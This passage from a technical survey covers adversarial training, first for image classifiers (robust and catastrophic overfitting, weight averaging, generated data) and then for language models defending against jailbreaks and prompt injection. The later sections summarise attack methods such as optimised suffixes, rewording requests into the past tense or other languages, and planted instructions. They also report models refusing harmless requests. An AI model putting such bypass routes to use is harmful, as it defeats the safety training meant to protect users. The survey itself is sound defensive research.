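Early stopping also explains much of TRADES's apparently large improvement over PGD training. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4%, but its released code stopped training one pass after the first drop in the learning rate, while the PGD networks it was compared with were fully trained. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to convergence, its error rose to 50.6%. Early-stopped PGD training reached 42.3% with the same architecture and attack. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all recent improvements. Under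 the stronger attacks that Gowal and colleagues later used, TRADES beat ordinary adversarial training by only 1 to 2 points.

Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, but these still led to robust overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse. On the smaller network, they then tested the usual remedies for overfitting, tuning each one. These included cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of images and of their labels.

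| Method | Robust error, best | Robust error, end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% (where it stopped) |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

The penalties and augmentations barely improved the best checkpoint, if at all. Cutout and mixup did reduce the damage from training too long. Only the extra images, which a classifier had labelled, gave a large improvement over early stopping.

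### Why the robust test error rises

One explanation is that 50,000 images are too few, since robust learning can require many more examples than standard learning. If so, overfitting should be worse with larger perturbations and milder with more data. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared four radii on CIFAR-10 and found severe overfitting at the larger ones and much less at 2/255. With the extra images, Rice and colleagues no longer saw a steady rise in robust test error, though it fluctuated by almost 10 points late in training. Both results fit the explanation, but they don't show what the network learns in the later passes that makes it less robust.

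An adversarially trained network may memorise individual training images. Some images already resemble another class, and an adversarial perturbation increases the resemblance, so the original label becomes partly wrong. Late in training, the network may be able to fit such images only by learning details specific to them. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists the memorisation of non-robust examples and sharp loss landscapes as the two main factors that empirical studies have identified in robust overfitting.

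An experiment by Wang and colleagues indirectly supports this explanation. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the correctly classified training images that a perturbation of only 0.8/255 could flip. Limiting the training perturbations of these images to 0.8/255, or removing them altogether, had little effect on the network's robustness, and a suitable small perturbation raised its standard accuracy. Weakening the perturbations of the other images made the network much less robust. Fully perturbing the images closest to the decision boundary during training therefore seems to help the network little on new images. Wrong labels cannot be the only cause of overfitting, however, because overfitting persisted in the linear experiments of Donhauser and colleagues even when no training perturbation crossed the true boundary.

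*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* offers a related explanation based on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Up to the best checkpoint, the network learns more of these shared features, which help with robust classification. As training reduces the robust loss further, the network relies more on features specific to one class.

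A network might also generalise well on clean inputs while only memorising how to resist attacks on its training images. More and colleagues cite recent theory on this possibility, and a simple construction illustrates it. Given a classifier g with low standard error, we can define a new classifier that outputs y_i for every input within ε of training image x_i, and g(x) everywhere else. If the ε-balls around differently labelled training images do not overlap, the new classifier makes no robust errors on the training set. But if a new image is more than 2ε from every training image, the adversary cannot move it into any of these balls, so the new classifier is as vulnerable as g on that image.

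Real networks are less extreme, since their robust test error at the end of training is well below 100%. But in three of the experiments by Rice and colleagues, standard error fell while boundary error rose, as one would expect if the later passes moved the network closer to this construction.

Fitting the perturbed training set does not always lead to robust overfitting. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, constructed networks with robust training error arbitrarily close to zero and good robust test error. Their proof requires well-separated classes and conditions on the data quality and the perturbation size. It shows that such networks exist but does not show that gradient descent finds them.

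The sharp-minimum explanation attributes robust overfitting to the shape of the loss as a function of the parameters. Suppose the training loss near its minimum is 50θ² for one network and 0.5θ² for another, and each test loss has the same shape with its minimum shifted by 0.1. At θ = 0 both networks have zero training loss, but the first has a test loss of 0.5 and the second 0.005. If later training leads into sharper minima, the test loss can rise while the training loss falls. Penalising sharpness is one way to test this explanation.

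*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. It reports that the non-zero-sum method of Robey and colleagues eliminates robust overfitting, but elsewhere claims only that the method mitigates the problem. Even if the method does prevent overfitting, it performed only slightly better against strong attacks than ordinary PGD training.

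### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy w̄ of the network's weights and updates it after every batch:

w̄ ← τw̄ + (1 − τ)w.

Training continues with the ordinary weights w, and the learner uses their running average w̄ for prediction. With τ = 0.9995, w̄ mostly reflects the last few thousand batches, which is several passes through CIFAR-10 at the usual batch size. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations of individual steps and often ends up in a flatter region of the loss.

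*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists two CIFAR-10 networks, with and without averaging, that have the same architecture and come from the same paper. Averaging raised robust accuracy from 61.56% to 62.54% and standard accuracy from 90.56% to 91.23%. All RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 here use ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 8/255.

Adversarial weight perturbation penalises sharp minima more directly by adding a second adversary, who may change the weights slightly. The learner minimises

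max over small v of (1/n) Σ_i max over x′ in A(x_i) of ℓ(f_(θ+v)(x′), y_i),

where the limit on v is proportional to the size of the weights in each layer. At each step, the learner perturbs the inputs, moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. A parameter vector scores well only if the robust loss stays low throughout its neighbourhood.

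According to Croce and colleagues, a WideResNet-34-10 trained this way has a robust accuracy of 56.17%, against 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same architecture. The comparison is uncontrolled, since other settings may have differed and weight decay alone can have an effect this large. With extra images and a WideResNet-28-10, the advantage over the self-training model of Carmon and colleagues was only 0.5 points, 60.04% against 59.53%. A smaller advantage would be expected if both remedies reduce the same overfitting.

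### Guidance from a network trained on clean images

A standard network, trained on clean images, has no robustness, but its predictions can still help an adversarially trained one. The robust network learns to reproduce, on a perturbed image, the class probabilities that the standard network gives to the unperturbed image. These probabilities contain more information than a single label, for example that a particular truck looks somewhat like a car.

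In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, Zhou and Pei (2025) argue that adversarial training misses some useful features and that this guidance helps recover them. In their model, 60% of the images in a class contain two useful features, 20% contain only the first and 20% only the second. Suppose the network has already learned the first feature. In standard training, learning the second always helps, because it lets the network classify the images that have no other useful feature. But in adversarial training, the second feature is at first easy to attack, so relying on it can make the network worse on images that contain both.

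With Zhou and Pei's constants and a small arithmetic error corrected, learning the second feature raises the probability of the correct class under attack from 0 to 0.20 for images that contain only that feature, but lowers it from 0.52 to 0.21 for images that contain both features. The average over all images falls by about 0.15, so adversarial training does not initially favour learning the second feature. The model mainly explains the loss of standard accuracy, and it describes only the early stage of learning a feature.

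In Zhou and Pei's experiments, whether guidance helped depended on the size of the network. They tested five published guidance methods on CIFAR-10 with a standard network as the teacher. All five raised accuracy under PGD on a WideResNet-34-10, from 56.8% to between 58.2% and 60.7%, but lowered it on the smaller ResNet-18, from 51.7% to between 45.8% and 50.8%. Zhou and Pei conclude that the standard network's predictions are too hard for a small robust network to reproduce.

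They therefore made the task easier in two ways. They started the robust network from the standard network's weights, and they divided the teacher's scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities, which made the probabilities less confident. With two classes and scores of 5 and 0, for example, a temperature of 5 lowers the top probability from 0.99 to 0.73. On ResNet-18, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 53.4% to 56.8%. The full method reached 51.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.7% for TRADES, and had slightly higher standard accuracy.

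### Real and generated images

Extra training images have produced larger gains than the other remedies. The RobustBench results below are all for a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10. The generated images come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps.

| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
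| with extra real images (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| with 100 million generated images (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| with images from a better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows come from the same paper and give the cleanest comparison, with extra real images adding 8.7 points of robust accuracy. In that paper's CIFAR-100 experiments, extra real images added 6.9 points, from 30.0% to 36.9%. The last two rows come from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, whose training methods also differed in other ways. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), this architecture reached 66.56% robust accuracy with real images and 64.20% with generated ones.

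The generators in the last two rows were trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so their output contains no new information about the true distribution. It still helps, probably because the classifier sees each image only rarely and so has less opportunity to memorise it. The generator also fills in plausible images between the training examples. Training a generator on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and then a classifier on its output gives a robust error of 29% under AutoAttack, whereas Mądry and colleagues measured 54% under the weaker PGD attack. Ordinary adversarial training therefore used the available examples inefficiently, and a shortage of examples cannot fully explain its earlier failure.

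### Larger networks and current results

A larger network improves robust accuracy more when training images are plentiful. Without extra images, *LAS-AT* (2022), which learns how to set the training attack, reached 56.26% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-34-10 and 57.61% with the much larger WideResNet-70-16. When Gowal and colleagues used extra real images, moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy from 62.76% to 65.87%. The same change raised it from 67.31% to 70.69% in the 2023 work with generated images.

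In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on network size, the number of training images and the quality of generated images. They fitted formulas to these results and used the formulas to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more data. Their best network reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 percentage points above the previous record.

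The same formulas predicted that robust accuracy would grow slowly with further computation and level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the perturbed images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of these images no longer showed the object named by the original label. So at a radius of 8/255, part of the remaining robust error comes from keeping the original label fixed rather than from a failure of the classifier. Both limits are extrapolations, and the human study was small.

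That network still leads the CIFAR-10 ranking. The most robust networks that Croce and colleagues list under ℓ∞ perturbations are as follows.

| Dataset | Radius | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.6 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 18.9 points |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) listed the same leaders for all three datasets. The top CIFAR-10 and ImageNet entries date from 2024 or earlier, so progress on this ranking has been slow since then.

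The differences in the table understate how much standard accuracy networks lose when trained for robustness, because they compare each network with itself. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with networks trained only for standard accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% standard accuracy, 5.9 points below the best standard network. On ImageNet, the ten most robust average 77.94%, which is 13.1 points below. Part of this difference comes from architecture. Robust models average 7.6 points below standard networks of the same or a similar architecture on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points below on ImageNet.

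Bunzel names a different CIFAR-10 network as the most robust, a MeanSparse model with 75.28% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues list the same model second, with 73.10%. Their figure may be lower because RobustBench is meant to report the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Fast adversarial training saves time by replacing PGD with a single gradient step, but it can fail in a separate way called catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes how accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly falls to 0% within a few passes, while accuracy under FGSM rises quickly.

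A network that has robustly overfitted resists attacks on its training images but not on new ones. After catastrophic overfitting, multi-step attacks succeed even on the training images, so the learner can detect the problem by running PGD on a training batch. Both can occur in single-step training. Rice and colleagues found that training on CIFAR-10 with FGSM steps of 10/255 eventually led to catastrophic overfitting. Steps of 7/255 avoided it, but the robust error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% by the end of training.

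A single step can miss a harmful perturbation. Suppose the margin along the gradient direction is 1 at the original image, −1 at a distance of ε/2, and 1 again at ε. FGSM steps directly to ε, where the prediction is correct, while PGD takes smaller steps and can reach the misclassified point at ε/2. A network can therefore achieve a low FGSM training loss without becoming robust if its output curves in this way.

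Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded this change in detail by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at radius 8/255. In one run, validation accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass. Pan then repeated the training and saved both the current weights and their moving average every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, the current weights changed as follows:

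- Accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%.
- Standard accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.
- The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two attacks no longer agreed at all.

The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their current ones, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but after the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along the same path. The gradient of the training loss therefore barely pushes the weights back towards the robust solution.

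Finer measurements gave some warning before accuracy under PGD collapsed. The agreement between the two attack directions declined over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. Images with small margins tended to lose their robustness first, and images lost robustness in a similar order in a second training run. A weak 3-step attack gave no warning, because the network's accuracy under it rose to 86% as the network failed under 10-step PGD. This is a clear case of gradient masking.

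According to *SORA*, existing remedies include starting FGSM from a random point, adding larger noise, adjusting the step size and penalising abnormal perturbations. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their moving average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than a set amount. Pan combined it with a training method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, this method suffered catastrophic overfitting in half of its runs without resets and in none with them. With resets, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% over four runs. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.15%, slightly better than a multi-step reference method, with about half the computation.

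The resets do not work for plain FGSM training, even though measurements from that training suggested them. Pan attributes this to a persistent drift that eventually moves the averaged weights away from the robust region too. In 4 of 11 published CIFAR-10 runs with catastrophic overfitting, the averaged weights also collapsed, 6 to 24 passes after the current weights did.

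## The same objective in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A pixel's brightness can rise by 1%, but a token can only be replaced by another, and changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. There is therefore no small distance within which every change to a prompt, the text a user gives the model, is harmless.

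For a language model, the perturbation set can contain every version of a prompt with 20 extra tokens at the end. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that set has about 10⁹⁰ members, and gradient steps do not lead from one member to another. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier method of training on such perturbations needed 2,565 model evaluations to find one.

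Continuous adversarial training perturbs the token embeddings instead of the tokens themselves. An embedding E(v) is the vector that the model's first layer substitutes for token v, and all later layers compute with these vectors. The adversary adds a vector δ_i of length at most ε to the i-th embedding, so projected gradient descent works as it does for images.

Each safety example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer y⁻ and a safe answer y⁺, such as a refusal. The learner minimises

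average over requests of [ log p_θ(y⁻ | E(x) + δ\*) − log p_θ(y⁺ | E(x) + δ\*) ] − average over ordinary prompts of log p_θ(y | x),

where δ\* is the permitted perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely. The last term is the standard loss on ordinary conversations. Without it, a model could do well by refusing everything. The adversary maximises only the first term in the brackets, so the bracket is not exactly a worst-case loss.

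In language models, the clean data are requests as originally written. A perturbed test input is another text, perhaps with added tokens or different wording, while the training perturbations are small changes to the token embeddings, so the two perturbation sets differ in kind. Xhonneux and colleagues used radii of 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. Two vectors of equal length at right angles are about 1.4 times their length apart, so a ball that small around a token's embedding usually contains no other token's embedding. The training perturbations also exclude prompts with more tokens than the original.

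Prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in a document that the model reads for a user, is closer to the image setting. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines the clean input as the user's instruction plus the document without the planted text. The right answer to the perturbed input is the answer the original model would give to the clean one, just as a stop sign with stickers on it keeps its label.

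### From perturbed embeddings to real text

The objective does not guarantee that robustness to perturbed embeddings carries over to text, but experiments show that it often does. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on perturbed embeddings. An attack that rewrites requests succeeded 10% of the time on one of these models, compared with 40% after the earlier text-based training, which needed 299 times as much computation. Fine-tuning another model on the same data without perturbations did not make it more robust. The loss under embedding attacks also correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with the loss under a suffix attack, though the reported p-value implies that this correlation was based on only four models.

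Adversarial training can give a model little protection against perturbations unlike those it was trained on. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) found that training on perturbed embeddings gave little protection against word substitutions in unfamiliar subject areas, and suggests that this is because the two kinds of perturbation differ. Training on altered text has a similar problem if the alterations are too uniform. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a spam filter on a few kinds of altered spelling. The filter came within 2.3 percentage points of one trained on every kind when tested on similar alterations it had not seen, but was 19.8 points behind on look-alike characters.

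Chen and colleagues searched over text directly, using the strongest of up to 240 candidate injections for each training example. They also changed the loss to use the original model's behaviour on the clean input as its reference. The previous best defence instead kept the model close to the original model's insecure behaviour on injected inputs. With 800 attempts per task, an attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against their 27-billion-parameter model and on 78.8% against the previous defence. Performance on nine benchmarks of general ability did not noticeably fall.

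### Training prompts and the population of prompts

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that most requests in the usual safety datasets are commands beginning with phrases such as "Tell me". The model trained with the earlier text-based method refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to "Could you please tell me a story?". It treated harmful requests the same way, so it had partly learned to refuse requests based on their phrasing.

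*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that adversarial training for language models has a general weakness. Training minimises the robust loss on a small fixed set of prompts, and a low loss on that set is a poor estimate of the robust loss over all the prompts that could draw out a harmful answer. Rephrasing a request in the past tense or translating it into another language can get past a model that resists elaborate optimised attacks.

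Hu and colleagues treat a reworded request as a new draw from the population of prompts rather than a perturbation of an old one. On this view, the plug-in argument fails because the training prompts are not independent draws from that population, so collecting more prompts in the same style would not help.

Hu and colleagues address this by generating more varied prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a prompt, but a diffusion language model learns the distribution of prompts and answers together, so it can start from a harmful answer and sample prompts that might have led to it. For each of about 100 harmful behaviours, they sampled 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were training. They then ran continuous adversarial training on the resulting 1,600 prompts.

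They tested two models on 100 harmful behaviours with five attacks. The figures below are percentages of behaviours for which an attack succeeded, except in the last column, which gives the share of safe but alarming-sounding questions the model answered.

| Model and training | Optimised suffix | Prompts from diffusion model | Any of five attacks | Safe questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
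| Llama3-8B, original | 39 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
| continuous | 4 | 88 | 88 | 46 |
| continuous plus text attacks | 4 | 77 | 77 | 46 |
| generated prompts, no perturbation | 20 | 23 | 88 | 54 |
| generated prompts, continuous | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92 | 99 | 100 | 75 |
| continuous | 9 | 92 | 93 | 54 |
| continuous plus text attacks | 5 | 75 | 75 | 39 |
| generated prompts, continuous | 5 | 14 | 18 | 46 |

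Llama3-8B trained on generated prompts without perturbations was still vulnerable to random respellings, which succeeded on 88% of behaviours. Training needed to include both varied prompts and a search for perturbations of each one.

The large improvement on Llama3-8B is almost entirely against one attack, which samples its prompts by the same method that produced the training prompts. The other four attacks succeeded on at most 13% of behaviours after ordinary continuous training and at most 8% after the new method. The test therefore shows that the model generalises to new prompts sampled the same way, but gives less evidence about prompts that people write. On Qwen2.5-14B, the new method also did better against three of the other four attacks, but the model answered fewer safe questions.

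Both the number and the quality of the generated prompts mattered. Going from one prompt per behaviour to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate on Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%. Using the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective raised it from 22% to 61%.

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound. For each harmful answer, the total variation distance between the true and generated distributions of prompts is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of prompts. Let η be the average of this distance over harmful answers. If the robust loss never exceeds M in absolute value, the robust losses over the true and generated populations differ by at most 2Mη, which is 0.2 when M = 1 and η = 0.1. The theorem assumes that η is small, but does not show this for any real generator. It also averages over the whole population of harmful answers, while training covered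 about 100 behaviours.

Hu and colleagues' experiments also depart from the theory by setting the embedding radius to ten million, so only the number of search steps, 20 or 40, limits the adversary. An exact search with that radius could replace every embedding in the prompt, and the worst-case loss would then hardly depend on the starting prompt. The choice of training prompts matters here because the search stops early.

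A remedy that needs less computation is to give difficult prompts more weight. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) weights each prompt in proportion to exp(loss/s), where s is a scale adjusted during training. At s = 1, a prompt with loss 3 counts 7.4 times as much as one with loss 1, and at s = 10 only 1.2 times as much. On Mistral-7B, this lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 10.0% to 5.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version of the method reduced it to zero, but the model answered only 65% of harmless queries. Reweighting cannot add styles of request that are missing from the training set.

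### A bound from in-context regression

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) used a much simpler model to study why perturbing embeddings should protect against changes to the text. In-context learning means inferring a task from examples in the prompt, without changing any parameters. Here each prompt contains N pairs (x_i, y_i) with y_i = w·x_i, followed by a query x_q whose label the model must predict. Each prompt has its own w, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the inputs are also normally distributed.

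The model is a single transformer layer with linear attention, which leaves out the usual nonlinearity. It first multiplies each input by a trainable embedding matrix W. In training, the adversary moves each embedded example by up to ε, and at test time it moves the last M raw inputs by up to ρ. It does not change the query in either case.

Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on the robust training loss, because the loss itself has no convenient solution. They also assume a special starting point and embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs. The solution resembles ridge regression. When the d input coordinates are independent with variance 1, W is s times the identity and N is large, the model predicts c·w·x_q, where

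c = s² / (s² + dε²).

With d = 10 and s = 1, a radius of 0.1 gives c = 0.91 and a radius of 0.3 gives c = 0.53. Tripling s brings c back to 0.91 at radius 0.3, so the radius matters only relative to the size of the embeddings. A model that can enlarge its embeddings can make a fixed training radius less effective.

For a general W with singular values σ_i (the factors by which it stretches space along different directions), the robust error at test time is at most of order

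(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σ_i σ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant.

The bound falls as the training radius grows, which is how Fu and Wang explain the carry-over from embeddings to inputs. The constant in the bound remains, however, because at a very large radius c is near zero and the model predicts zero for every query. The bound shows that training limits the damage an adversary can do, but not that the model predicts well.

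It also favours embedding matrices with similar singular values. For ε = 1, the fraction is 15.1 when the singular values are 2 and 0.5, but 1.4 when both are 1.25. Fu and Wang therefore add the penalty β Σ_i (σ_i − σ̄)² to continuous adversarial training, where σ̄ is the mean singular value.

The experiments covered six models. Each entry below gives the result of ordinary continuous training first and the result of training with the penalty second. The win rate is how often a judge model chose the tested model's answers over those of an older reference model.

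| Model | Win rate | Suffix attack succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 36.7%, 65.1% | 12.6%, 16.4% | 7.8%, 16.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.8%, 29.1% | 7.4%, 7.6% | 12.2%, 16.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 67.5%, 65.8% | 23.6%, 15.6% | 13.4%, 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.7%, 29.7% | 3.4%, 2.4% | 5.0%, 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.1%, 74.1% | 20.6%, 16.8% | 15.2%, 13.6% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8%, 40.4% | 18.0%, 16.0% | 4.4%, 3.6% |

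Vicuna and Mistral gave much better answers but resisted these attacks less well, while the other four models did the reverse. Llama-2 became much more robust with a small loss in quality, but Llama-3.1's win rate fell 16 points with very little gain in robustness.

These changes are hard to attribute to the penalty, because the runs with the penalty also weighted the robust loss at 0.1 instead of 0.5, which could by itself explain the pattern in Vicuna and Mistral. Varying β between 0.2 and 1 on two models produced no steady trend. The theorem about linear transformers may be a useful guide to real ones, but these experiments are weak evidence that it is.

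### Clean demonstrations and a perturbed query

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied a problem much closer to the one in earlier sections. The prompt contains N clean labelled examples of a new classification task, and the adversary changes only the query. Kumano asked whether a model adversarially trained once, on other tasks, can be robust on the new task without further training.

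In every task, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the input is y·Ua, where a is normal with mean μ and covariance Σ. The rotation U differs between tasks, while μ and Σ stay the same. Training on T tasks minimises

(1/T) Σ_t max over ‖Δ‖2 ≤ ε of ℓ( y_t f_θ(x_t + Δ; D_t) ),

where D_t is the set of clean examples in prompt t and ℓ is a convex loss such as the logistic loss.

If the learner knew the task, the best robust classifier would again use a ridge formula, with weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ rotated by U, where τ rises from zero as the radius grows. Kumano proved that a deep enough linear transformer that minimises the training objective comes close to this classifier on tasks it has never seen. With high probability, its robust error exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times 1/√T + 1/N. More training tasks cannot make up for too few examples in the prompt, or vice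 versa.

"Deep enough" means at least r layers, where r is the number of distinct variances among the directions that carry signal. A direction with variance λ should get a weight proportional to 1/(λ + τ). Each extra layer lets the model use one more power of Σ, and a polynomial with r coefficients can match 1/(λ + τ) at r different values of λ. Depth r is sufficient but not always necessary. In one simulation with r = 10, two layers came close to the optimum.

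Standard training reaches the lowest robust error only if r = 1. With two or more distinct variances, its robust error stays above the minimum by a fixed amount, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Adversarial training loses standard accuracy under the same condition. For example, with μ = (1, 0.2), variances 1 and 0.01, and an adversary of radius 0.3, the limiting errors are:

| Training | Weights, up to scale | Standard error | Robust error |
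|---|---|---|---|
| standard | (1, 20) | 1.3% | 67% |
| adversarial | (1, 0.84) | 12.2% | 22% |

The second coordinate is useful on clean queries because it is precise, but easy to attack because it is small. If both variances were equal, the two kinds of training would give the same direction and neither error would increase.

Robust prediction can also need longer prompts. When μ has length of order √d and the adversary can cancel all but a fixed amount of it, one example in the prompt is enough to get within a given distance of the lowest standard error, but getting equally close to the lowest robust error takes on the order of √d examples. Schmidt and colleagues found the same growth in the number of examples needed for ordinary training sets.

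The guarantee applies to a global minimiser of the training objective. Kumano proved convergence of gradient-based training only for two layers, with a single trained matrix and r at most 2. In simulations with 100 dimensions, 1,000 training tasks and 1,000 examples per prompt, ten-layer models had 98.4% standard accuracy and 45.1% robust accuracy after standard training, compared with 94.0% and 77.6% after adversarial training.

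Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on compressed features of photographs and tested them on classes absent from training. On the Caltech-256 dataset, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. These models are small and take image features as input, so it is still unknown whether a full-size language model could transfer robustness to new tasks in this way.
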